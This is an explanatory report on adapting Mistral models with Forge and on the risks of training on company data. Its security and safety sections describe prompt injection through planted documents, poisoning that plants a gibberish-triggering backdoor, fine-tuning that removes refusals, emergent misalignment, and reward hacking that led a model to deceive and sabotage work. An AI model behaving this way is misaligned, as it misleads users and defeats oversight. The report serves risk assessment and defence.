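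For recalling company facts, then, the evidence favours retrieval first, with training as a useful addition if the company can afford enough rewritten text.

### Vocabulary

The case for training is stronger when the company's language differs from ordinary text. A technician who writes "the ram is hunting on the downstroke" may mean that it moves unevenly, and a model has to understand this before it can search for the cause. Phoenix's improvement on the Home Team's vocabulary also supports training, although HTX didn't test whether a glossary would have done as well.

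The timing of training may matter too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compared mixing specialised text into pre-training with saving it for fine-tuning. In a controlled experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, including translation examples early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the other pre-training text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. In the experiments on music notation, mixing 10% or 20% general text into later training slowed overfitting, but those models still performed worse than those trained on the notation from the start.

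These results measure how well a model predicts specialised text, not whether it uses a term correctly in an answer, and none of the models could look anything up. Most customers start from an existing model, so they are choosing between continued pre-training and a glossary in the input. A glossary of 500 terms at 30 tokens each takes up 15,000 tokens, which a current model can easily read. Alternatively, the software can retrieve only the entries it needs. No published study compares these options on the same company vocabulary. Continued pre-training is the more plausible choice when whole documents are written in unfamiliar language, and a glossary is more plausible when only a few hundred terms are unfamiliar.

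### Procedures

A model can quote a procedure and still not follow it. Suppose a manufacturer requires technicians to notify the regional office before ordering parts for a press under warranty, unless a production line has stopped. To act correctly, a model has to check the warranty, ask whether a line has stopped, and notify the office before ordering parts if the rule applies, even if the customer is impatient.

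Companies usually put such rules in the model's input. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), by researchers at the University of Illinois and Amazon, describes a way to train the rules into an agent instead. The method sorts a policy into facts, required behaviours and conditions, then generates different training examples for each. It shortened prompts by up to 97.3% on a benchmark of generated policies, which would save money on every request. The researchers also found that complex policies, which need more reasoning, are harder to train into a model.

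However, a shorter prompt doesn't necessarily make the model follow the policy better. The strongest alternative would be to keep the current policy in the input and also train the model on examples of people applying it well, but no fair test has compared this combination with either method alone. Until one does, keeping the text in the input is safer for rules that change, because an engineer can check which version the model received. Training on examples makes most sense for rules that stay the same, such as asking about the warranty first.

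### Private code

The best industrial comparison comes from Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested six open coding models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on the company's internal C++ code. In each test, the model read 20 lines and had to write the next one exactly. For retrieval, the software searched 120,000 files (401 million tokens) for similar functions. For training, the models learned to predict the next token in the same files. The table shows average scores over 50,000 test cases.

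| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Original models | 24.8% |
| Retrieval of the functions that the code calls | 27.0% |
| Training | 44.2% |
| Keyword retrieval of similar code | 53.8% |
| Training and keyword retrieval | 57.4% |

Keyword search beat every embedding model tested, and retrieval with the worst embedding model was no better than adding random code. Training made the system less dependent on good search. It raised the score from 41.6% to 52.1% with a mediocre embedding model, but by less than 4 points with keyword search. Going from 90,000 to 120,000 files raised the score by 2.3 points for keyword retrieval and by only 0.35 for training.

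Building the keyword index for retrieval took two minutes, while training took between 3.5 and 41 hours on eight GPUs. But the retrieved code made the average input about ten times as long and cut the number of tokens processed per second by 78%, a drawback for a tool that has to keep up with someone typing. Training reduced the models' average score on a standard test of writing Python functions from 44.7% to 34.0%, though replay might have limited that loss.

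Wang and colleagues' results probably overstate how much retrieval would help with the manufacturer's private language. The models could already write C++, and large codebases contain many similar functions, so the next line was often close to something the search had found. The test also required models to predict a single line exactly, which penalises correct code written differently and doesn't show whether a model can write a whole routine that works.

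The experiments with unfamiliar library functions described earlier suggest that retrieved documentation would often not be enough for a language the model has never seen. The most promising way to teach the model to write the language is therefore continued pre-training on the private code, followed by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a simulator. Retrieval can then supply the specific valve numbers and functions. But this is an inference from similar cases. A fair test would give the trained model and a strong general agent the same documentation and simulator, have both write complete routines, and count how many work.

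### Has anyone tested a Forge model against retrieval?

No published study appears to compare a model trained with Forge against a well-built retrieval system. The published accounts of the HTX and Ericsson projects include no such comparison. Mistral 7B appears in two of the comparisons above, but both of those comparisons predate Forge, and the researchers did the training themselves.

Han and colleagues' work on synthetic text is the closest research to what Forge customers do, and DSO, one of the first Forge customers, supported it. The work didn't use Forge, and its models had at most 14 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Phoenix. Its results make it plausible that a Forge model could beat simple retrieval on a limited set of documents, and that adding retrieval would improve it further.

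Before signing up for a large project, a customer could test which method is most reliable for its own archive. It would need a few hundred real questions that had not been given to any generator, sorted into facts, vocabulary, procedures and skills. It could then spend the same amount on a Forge model and on the best available general model with hybrid search, a reranker and permission to search repeatedly. It should also test the Forge model with that search system, since the combination did best in both Han and colleagues' tests and Tencent's.

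## What are the risks of putting company data into a model's weights?

A model may repeat anything it learns from a company's documents, and its weights hold no record of who is allowed to see it. Mistral's main confidentiality promise addresses a different risk, that the vendor will see the data. When customers train on their own machines, Salamanca told VentureBeat, "we don't see anything of it". The promise covers less if the customer trains on Mistral's clusters, which Forge also allows, or brings in Mistral's scientists, who would probably have to read some of the text to help prepare it. It also doesn't stop the model from revealing restricted data to the press manufacturer's thousand engineers, or to its customers if the manufacturer ships the model inside a press.

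### Memorisation and extraction

Researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction. They give the model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the exact original words. The probability that it does so is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token:

p = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the text before it. If every token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.9, the model reproduces the whole continuation about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it does so 61% of the time. For text outside the training data, the product is normally so small that nobody would ever see the exact passage.

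*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages from a large collection of books in its training data. Yet 91% of the first Harry Potter novel lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was under 0.4%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A company can't tell much from such averages about whether a particular contract or salary is safe.

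Repetition is one likely reason for the difference between the two novels, since famous books appear in many copies and quotations. To test its effect, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on data containing email addresses and phone numbers, then gave each model the text that preceded an address or number. In one experiment with Google's Gemma 2, they varied how often the same 50 items appeared in the data. The model output none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, and 90% at ten. Gemma 3 was much more resistant, with only 7.7% output at twenty repetitions and 61.7% at fifty in the main experiment. The set-up made extraction fairly easy, because part of the training trained the models to output personal details.

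Repetition matters less when the model doesn't have to produce the details as answers. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues trained models on German hospital reports in which patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the input. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. A technician's name in the header of a thousand fault reports may therefore be safer than a phone number that is the correct answer in ten training examples.

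Larger models generally memorise more of their training text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies and other texts into training data up to 256 times, then trained models on it from scratch. Their model with 8 billion weights memorised the texts after fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion. Models memorised the texts less when the same number of copies was mixed into 500 billion tokens of training text instead of 100 billion. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them.

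These findings are unfavorable for continued pre-training, which uses the company's documents last and in a comparatively small run. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a slight rise in verbatim output over three stages of such training. If the manufacturer trains on its archive twice in a run of 4 billion tokens, each document appears about three times as often per token as a text that Wei and colleagues inserted 16 times into 100 billion tokens. Two exposures are still few, so most documents probably could not be extracted word for word.

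But a model can reveal a document's contents without repeating it exactly. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on paraphrased biographies, and at high levels of repetition, private details were easier to extract from that model using only a person's name. Training on varied restatements also makes a model learn company facts well. So a manufacturer that generates hundreds of versions of every fault report to teach its engineers' assistant also makes any customer's name in those reports easier to recover.

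### Reducing what the model can reveal

The simplest protection is to leave sensitive text out of the training data. The manufacturer can exclude salary and legal files, replace customers' names with codes, and remove duplicates. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained without them. Filtering is imperfect, however, and a filter that finds 99% of 200,000 phone numbers would still leave 2,000 in the data.

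Differentially private training instead limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular example was in the data. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from models trained this way in 9,600 attempts, even at fifty repetitions. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise was unreliable, and with Gemma 3 it was followed by a rise in extraction at fifty repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

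The noise reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Gemma 2 fell from 86.3% to 73.8%, and Llama 3.2 fell from 80.7% to 47.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The mathematical guarantee also normally covers single examples, so it may not protect a plan for a new press that is spread over hundreds of emails. A company could use this method for a narrow task on personal data, but it would be a poor way to teach a model an entire archive.

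### The salary file

Suppose the archive includes a salary file that only a few people in human resources may open, and a technician asks what the head of maintenance earns. Before it searches, a retrieval system can use the technician's login to exclude every document the technician may not read. The model then never receives the salary file, so no wording of the question can get the figure out of it.

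A model trained on a company's salary file uses the same weights whether a technician or the head of human resources is asking. The company can instruct the model to keep salaries secret or add a filter that blocks suspicious answers. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that such filters are inadequate because they can't trace an answer back to the documents behind it. A filter might block a salary figure but miss "about twice what a senior technician makes".

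Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a strict rule: a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. The company then has to choose between training on more documents and serving more people. In the manufacturer's case, the choices might look like this:

| Who may use the model | People | Documents all of them may read | People × documents |
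|---|---|---|---|
| All engineers | 1,000 | 600,000 | 600 million |
| The design department | 200 | 850,000 | 170 million |
| Directors with full access | 5 | 1,000,000 | 5 million |

One of Microsoft's methods picks the option with the largest product in the last column, which here is the model for all engineers. Finding the best combination in a large company can take too long, so the software tries the existing permission lists and keeps the best result. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the rule because it offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product, but the reasoning is sound for secrets that must never leak. For ordinary manuals, many companies could accept a small risk of a leak.

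One compromise is to train separate adapters. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* describes a system that trains some LoRA adapters on the original data and others on masked data, then loads the appropriate one for each request. The manufacturer could give human resources an adapter trained on that department's files and keep those files out of other departments' adapters. Adapters are small, but the work grows quickly when permissions overlap. Five restricted collections allow 32 combinations of access, and each combination might need its own adapter and tests. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also identifies this extra work as a drawback.

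Another approach trains one adapter to answer differently depending on the user's role. The data is not kept separate, so protection depends on the model having learned when to refuse. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) did not test what happens when a company adds or changes roles after training. With retrieval, an employee who moves to another department gets the new permissions the next time they ask a question.

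That advantage depends on checking permissions early. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval, cites a test in which systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another test, enforcing permissions inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The permission labels also have to be right. If someone saves a salary file in a public folder, the search engine will treat it as public.

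Document permissions also can't stop every inference. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless fragments into something sensitive. For example, if a technician is allowed to see a department's total payroll and everyone's pay except the manager's, subtraction gives the manager's salary. Bhatt and colleagues stress that when an assistant drafts a reply to a customer, the search should use only documents that both the employee and the customer are allowed to see.

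### Deleting a document

A former employee asks the manufacturer to erase her personal data. In a retrieval system, an administrator removes the documents from the archive and the index, and later answers can't draw on them. But *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado et al., 2026) found evidence that, in all three popular vector search systems it examined, deletion only hid the vectors from searches and left them on disk. The company therefore has to rebuild the index from time to time and deal with backups. The paper recommends encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and prevented any recovery in its tests.

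The dependable way to remove documents from a model's weights is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw them and train again without them. This may be practical for the manufacturer, since continued pre-training of Small 4 on its archive would take only about 100 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, plus post-training. It could collect deletion requests and retrain every few months. But it would also have to find every synthetic example generated from her documents and delete the old model versions kept for rollback. Retraining a model on the scale of Phoenix after each request is not feasible.

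Unlearning methods adjust a trained model's weights to try to remove the influence of selected data. Tests suggest that they often hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability. On average, the models showed 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantization to 4 bits per weight and 83% after it. The same year, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned "unlearned" models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts that they had left out of the fine-tuning.

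Szep and colleagues had better results with UnDial, which lowers the scores of sensitive tokens and trains the model to match its own adjusted output. UnDial and preference training generally balanced privacy and usefulness better than differential privacy and a form of regularisation, both applied during fine-tuning. But the researchers applied UnDial to one set of names and measured leakage with a different set. This showed that the model became less likely to reveal names in general, which is useful, but not that information about a particular person had been removed. A test like this wouldn't justify a company telling the former employee that her data is gone.

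### Personal data and European regulators

European data-protection authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that language models don't store personal data, because their weights hold only abstract relationships between fragments of text. On that view, a person's right to erasure applies to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

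In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious position in its Opinion 28/2024. Its central point, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, is that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) reports that regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it or obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Noor and colleagues' models with frequently repeated phone numbers would clearly fail that test, while a model trained on carefully cleaned press manuals might pass.

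According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, authorities can fine a developer that trains a model unlawfully and order it to delete the training data or even the model. A manufacturer that trained on a few thousand personnel files without a legal basis could therefore lose its whole investment, so it should establish the legal basis before training begins.

### When the index leaks

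A retrieval index is a valuable target because it keeps the archive in an easily searchable form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication at all. It also warns that anyone who can read the vectors can in effect read the documents, which somewhat overstates what the vectors alone reveal. Chakraborttii and colleagues turned deleted vectors back into text and recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from short biographies, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. But most company systems store the original passage next to its vector, so a thief wouldn't need to reconstruct the text.

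A stolen index is therefore usually worse than a stolen model, because the index contains every document in full, whereas a thief can extract from the model only what it has memorised. The manufacturer needs to protect the index and its backups as strictly as the archive.

Blocking quotations in a model's answers doesn't prevent leaks either. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, models could read protected passages, but a filter removed any run of eight copied words from their answers. The filter cut copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a Qwen model with 8 billion weights.

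### Planted text

Someone who can add a document to the archive may be able to change the system's answers. A supplier could upload a manual containing a false torque setting, or an instruction telling the model to recommend the supplier's own seals. The second attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text. In 2024, Zou and colleagues added five false passages per target question to a collection of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time.

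Defences include screening documents before they enter the index, comparing several passages before answering, and limiting what the model can do after reading outside text. Liu and colleagues found that 92% of the studies they surveyed reported better protection, but only 11 of the 118 let attackers adapt over several queries. One adaptive attack made document detectors miss about 96% of the planted text. For the manufacturer, controlling who can add documents and showing technicians the source of each answer are probably more useful than any detector.

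Planted documents can also affect a model trained on the archive. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the manufacturer's archive, that would be one document in 4,000. An administrator who finds a planted document can remove it from an index that day, but a trained model keeps the behaviour until someone trains it out or replaces the model.

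### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A finished model refuses many harmful requests because its developer trained it to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that further training can undo this. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed most of its safeguards. Harmless data also weakened them, which is more worrying for ordinary companies. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

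Those models are long out of date, so the percentages don't predict what would happen to Small 4. The model loses its refusals through ordinary forgetting. Examples in which the assistant always does as asked make compliance more likely, and nothing in them reinforces refusal. Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches made the damage worse, and that adding safety examples to the data reduced it without fully restoring the original behaviour. The manufacturer should therefore include refusals in its replay data.

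### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, giving dangerous advice or writing that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate was as high as 50% in some models.

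The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training data asked for it for a security class. This suggests the model learned something like the character of an assistant who deceives its users, not just a habit of writing bad code.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why training a model on bad answers in one field can make it harmful in many others. They found that a model can learn to give bad answers in that field only, but that becoming generally harmful is a more efficient and stable way to fit the examples. When they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other fields, the damage stayed narrow. OpenAI researchers had shown in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

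Reinforcement learning can have the same result if the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during this kind of training also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged other work. Preventing the cheating was one remedy. Another was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75–90% even though the model kept cheating.

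The manufacturer is unlikely to train on deliberately malicious code, but its archive may contain routines that bypass a safety guard or hide a fault from the operator. Training the model to answer ordinary requests with such routines could teach it to behave badly outside programming too. Engineers should remove these examples or label them as faulty. They should also test the finished model on subjects outside its job, since a test of code translation would not reveal the problem.

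### Models with no safety training

A model trained from scratch starts out with no training in refusing harmful requests. Pre-training teaches it to continue whatever kind of text it has seen, including threats, fraud and dangerous instructions from the web. Filtering out such material reduces what the model can say but doesn't teach it when to refuse. The manufacturer would have to collect examples of harmful requests and good refusals, train the model on them, and hire people to look for failures. A customer who continues training from a base checkpoint would have to do much the same work.

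HTX and Mistral were in that position with Phoenix. According to the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, they used replay in the instruction tuning partly to retain safety, and asked the people who ranked answers to consider harmfulness. They then tested the finished model against a policy document drawn up for Singapore:

- It refused 97.6% of harmful requests involving images, including ones in which the user claimed official authority or described an emergency.
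- Attempts to override its instructions succeeded in 6% of cases, and attempts to make it reveal them in 8%.
- It gave in to users' errors or encouraged their delusions in an average of 28.5% of tests designed to provoke this.

The first two results are good, and the report describes Phoenix's resistance to attacks and sycophancy as largely matching that of other leading models. But Phoenix agreed with a mistaken user more than a quarter of the time, which is a real weakness in a model meant to help officials draft policy, although the tests are designed to pressure the model. Another language model judged many of the answers, and HTX wrote some of the tests.

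The report gives no safety scores for Medium 3.1, so these figures don't show whether adaptation made the model safer or less safe. The most useful comparison would give Phoenix and Mistral's finished Medium 3.1 the same requests and system instructions. A Forge customer could ask for that comparison before accepting its own model.

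## What does a Forge customer pay for, own and answer for?

Mistral has not published a price for Forge. The product page has a link to contact an expert instead of a price list. Mistral does publish plans for Vibe and Studio.

Salamanca told VentureBeat that a customer who trains on its own GPUs pays Mistral a licence fee for the platform and nothing for computing. Salamanca said two optional services cost extra: work on the customer's data pipelines, and "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's team. Customers who train on Mistral's machines presumably pay for computing too.

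The free computing is worth less than it sounds, because the customer still has to buy or rent the GPUs. It also saves little on a small project. By the earlier estimate, the press manufacturer could continue training Small 4 on its archive for about $300 of GPU time. Hiring one Mistral scientist for 60 days at an assumed $2,000 a day would cost $120,000, or 400 times as much. Computing would be a much larger expense for Phoenix. Its 1.25 trillion tokens of continued pre-training would take about 640,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or $1.9 million at $3 an hour.

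### Where training can run

Customers can train on Mistral's own clusters, on Mistral Compute (its dedicated infrastructure service), or in their own data centres. According to the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, the Phoenix team did the continued pre-training on an on-premises cluster of Nvidia GB200 processors and most of the post-training on a separate H100 cluster, so that it could run experiments in parallel. In each stage, the team set aside at least one machine to score checkpoints and to replace any machine that failed, and hardware did fail a few times.

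Most of Mistral's customers already run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, published in August 2026. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, though. For customers who need more, Mistral now sells European Compute Units, multi-year commitments to capacity that it is building. Kitson reports that customers can use the units to train, adapt and run models, and that Mistral aims for 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. The manufacturer's training run would finish overnight on 32 GPUs, so a multi-year commitment would make sense only if the manufacturer also used that capacity to serve the model to its engineers.

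A customer who uses its own machines takes on more responsibility. Mistral AI (2026) sets out general terms for its products on customer infrastructure, which took effect a week after the Forge launch. They don't name Forge, and a Forge contract may differ, but they show what Mistral normally asks for:

- The customer alone is responsible for configuring its machines, and Mistral isn't liable for interruptions or data loss on them.
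- Mistral may audit the customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, until a year after the agreement ends. The customer must give the auditors access to its premises and computer systems.
- If an audit finds unauthorised copies of a Mistral product, Mistral may require the customer to destroy them.
- If anyone gains unauthorised access to the weights, the customer must tell Mistral immediately and pay for reasonable steps to limit the damage to Mistral.

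An auditor could therefore later visit the machines that hold the data without breaking Salamanca's promise that Mistral sees none of it during on-premises training. Before signing, a defence laboratory or a hedge fund would want to limit the right to audit.

### What the customer holds at the end

Ownership of a Forge model is less simple in the public contracts than in Mistral's marketing, because the model contains several things that can belong to different people. On its home page, Mistral tells customers that the intelligence they create with Forge is "uniquely yours". It also describes the Phoenix models as "built and owned by HTX" and says HTX chose Mistral partly because it was willing to share weights and methods.

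Ownership is clearest for the customer's data. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause from Mistral's commercial terms under which the customer keeps its rights in its data and owns all output. Output normally means the text a model writes. The weights of a trained model are neither the customer's data nor output in that sense, so a customer should have the contract name them explicitly.

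Mistral also keeps its rights in the base model when a customer owns the changes to it. This hardly matters with Small 4, because the Apache licence continues to apply whatever happens to the manufacturer's relationship with Mistral. A base under the modified MIT licence is riskier for a large company. The Devstral 2 version of that licence applies the revenue limit to "any derivatives, modifications, or combined works", including ones made by third parties, and lets Mistral refuse a commercial licence. A manufacturer above the limit could pay for the training and have the finished model, yet have no right to use it. If Mistral never published the base's weights, as with Medium 3.1, the customer has only the rights in its contract. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers who receive weights through a cloud partner to treat them as highly confidential.

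Mistral states on its pricing page that its open-weight models are Apache-licensed for research and individual use, but that commercial users need a Mistral licence with separate terms for derivatives. The Apache licence doesn't require commercial users to get another licence. For a model that Mistral released under Apache, the licence text should prevail over the pricing page.

If the manufacturer trains on Mistral's machines, it also has to get the model out. In September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded new terms for products on Mistral's infrastructure. They include a process for switching to another provider, a list of assets that customers can export, a list of those they can't, and extra responsibilities for custom models trained with a "Mistral AI Training Product". Mistral probably included the lists because the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to make switching possible. Before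 training starts, the manufacturer should find out which list covers its weights.

It should also settle what happens to the training recipes. Salamanca presents these as a large part of what customers pay for, but Mistral hasn't said publicly whether customers may keep using them after the platform licence ends. HTX appears to have learned a good deal from Mistral's methods. A customer with less access might own a model that it can run but not retrain. A customer can test this by loading the final checkpoint into ordinary open-source software, with the cleaned data and recorded settings, and training it for another hour without Forge.

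When a customer reports content that a model generated, Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* give Mistral a perpetual right to use the associated customer content to improve its products. If an engineer reports a bad answer about an unreleased press, for example, that content may include the engineer's question.

### What ownership protects against

A company with its own copy of the weights doesn't have to accept a vendor's changes, while users of hosted models have only the notice period to adapt. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* sets that period at six months for production models on its shared API and one month for third-party models. After a model is retired, every request to it fails. Microsoft has promised at least 90 days' notice for hosted models. Google Cloud also switches off its hosted open models at retirement, but it recommends alternatives that customers can deploy themselves.

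A customer can own its model and still see the base become outdated, as happened quickly with Phoenix. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025) confirms that the company deprecated the model on 22 May 2026 and recommends Medium 3.5 instead, but gives no retirement date. ChangeRadar's *Mistral* page, which copied the dates from Mistral's model table in June, puts retirement at 31 August. That was about three months' notice, half of what the current policy promises. By November, Mistral AI's *Models Overview* had Medium 3.1 in a combined list of deprecated and retired models, marked as applying only to the shared API, so the retirement didn't apply to the copy that HTX trained. The legal page *Mistral Medium 3.0* still gives its status as active.

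Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) shows that Mistral also deprecated this recommended successor on 31 October, after releasing it on 28 April, and now directs users to Large 4. If HTX had started to rebuild Phoenix on Medium 3.5 in May, it would have had an outdated base again within six months.

HTX can keep the old model, which avoids the cost of new training and preserves behaviour its staff have tested. But the model will fall further behind newer ones, and the software around it may stop supporting it. For example, GitLab's coding platform lets companies connect models they host themselves. Customers may still use Mistral 7B and two Mixtral models, but GitLab no longer provides technical support for them, according to its *Deprecation of Early Mistral Models*. The owner of an old model gradually takes over work that other people used to do, such as keeping it running on new processors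 and fixing security holes in the serving software.

The alternative is to repeat the training on a newer base. With Large 4, the computing would actually cost less than the first time, because Large 4 uses only 49 billion weights per token. Training it on the same 1.25 trillion tokens takes

6 × 49 billion × 1.25 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ operations

That is about 255,000 GPU-hours, or $770,000 at $3 an hour, if the GPUs work as efficiently as on a dense model. HTX would then have to run a model that takes up 2,000 gigabytes instead of about 250, and repeat the post-training and safety tests. It would probably also need Mistral's help to get a base checkpoint of Large 4.

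A company can check whether repeating the whole run is worthwhile before committing to it. It can test the new base model on its regression suite with the relevant documents in the input, then train on a few per cent of the data and see how much the scores improve. If only the facts have changed, it can add the new documents to a search index without retraining the model.

HTX owns its model but has kept working with Mistral. HTX says the two signed a master agreement in 2026 that extends their work to robotics and video. The agency is free to leave, but its next model still depends on Mistral's base models and researchers.

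### Gartner's caution and Mistral's answer

In *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026), published two days after the launch, the research firm Gartner warned technology leaders to weigh their wish for customised, fully owned models against the extra work of managing the models' life cycle, governing them and finding people who can do both.

The audit and security duties above are part of the governance work, and the rapid replacement of Medium 3.1 illustrates the life-cycle problem. Phoenix is an example of the staffing a project can require, since most of its core contributors came from HTX even with Mistral's help. The manufacturer's project would use thousands of times less computing power, but it would still need people who can prepare the data, judge the model's answers and decide when to retrain.

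Mistral argues that embedded scientists and tested recipes make up for missing expertise, a case Salamanca made to VentureBeat before Gartner published its note. HTX's experience partly supports her. Mistral writes that building such a capability from scratch can take years and that its help gave HTX clear frameworks for training, data and evaluation. But this is the vendor's account, and HTX began with its own engineers and computing infrastructure. An embedded scientist can get a first model trained, but most of the life-cycle work comes after the scientist leaves. If nobody at the manufacturer understands the training run by then, the company will have to pay for the scientist again each time the base model changes.

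Forge's recipes are probably useful, but Salamanca went too far when she said that no other platform provides real recipes that work. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, so a skilled team can repeat the training steps. Forge's recipes may still suit Mistral's models better and save a less experienced team time. The customer remains responsible for governance, such as deciding who may use a model trained on restricted files.

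### Amazon's Nova Forge

Amazon launched a similar product, Nova Forge, in December 2025, three months before Mistral launched Forge. It lets customers continue training Amazon's Nova models from checkpoints saved during pre-training, during an intermediate stage or after post-training. They can mix their own documents with training data that Amazon has prepared, and use reinforcement learning with rewards calculated by their own software. CNBC reported a launch price of $100,000 a year, not including help from Amazon's experts. Customers pay for computing separately.

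Amazon's public offer is better than Mistral's in that it includes suitable replay data as a standard feature, whereas Mistral hasn't promised every Forge customer the access that HTX had. But Nova's weights stay inside Amazon's cloud, so the manufacturer could train a Nova model on its archive but couldn't install it on a press in a factory without an internet connection.

### The other training services

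The table compares Forge with its main rivals. The Amazon entries date from the launch of Nova Forge, and most entries for the other rivals date from late 2025. These companies often change the models and methods they offer, so a buyer should check the entries again.

| Service | Training stages open to the customer | Can the customer take the weights away? | Can training run on the customer's premises? |
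|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Forge | Pre-training, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | HTX did; otherwise depends on the base's licence and the contract | Yes |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Continued training from early, middle or late checkpoints; fine-tuning; reinforcement learning | No | No |
| OpenAI | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, each on selected models | No | No |
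| Google | Supervised and preference tuning of Gemini; any stage for open models on rented clusters | Not for Gemini; yes for open models | Not for Gemini tuning |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on selected hosted models; any stage for open models on rented machines | Not for OpenAI's models; yes for open models | Planned in at least one project, for its own small model |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with LoRA | Yes, the adapter, which works with a downloadable base | No, but the finished model can run there |

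OpenAI has also gone beyond its standard services for a few customers. In November 2023 it announced a Custom Models programme in which a dedicated group of its researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for a selected organisation, including additional pre-training on the organisation's field. Reports at the time put the starting price at $2 million to $3 million. Salamanca's remark that no competitor sells embedded scientists with its training platform may have been true of the standard services in March 2026, but the idea of providing researchers along with model training wasn't new.

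### Are the rivals cloud-only and shallow?

Salamanca told VentureBeat that the big cloud companies' tools are unavailable to customers who want to train on their own premises, and that most offer simplified interfaces without enough control.

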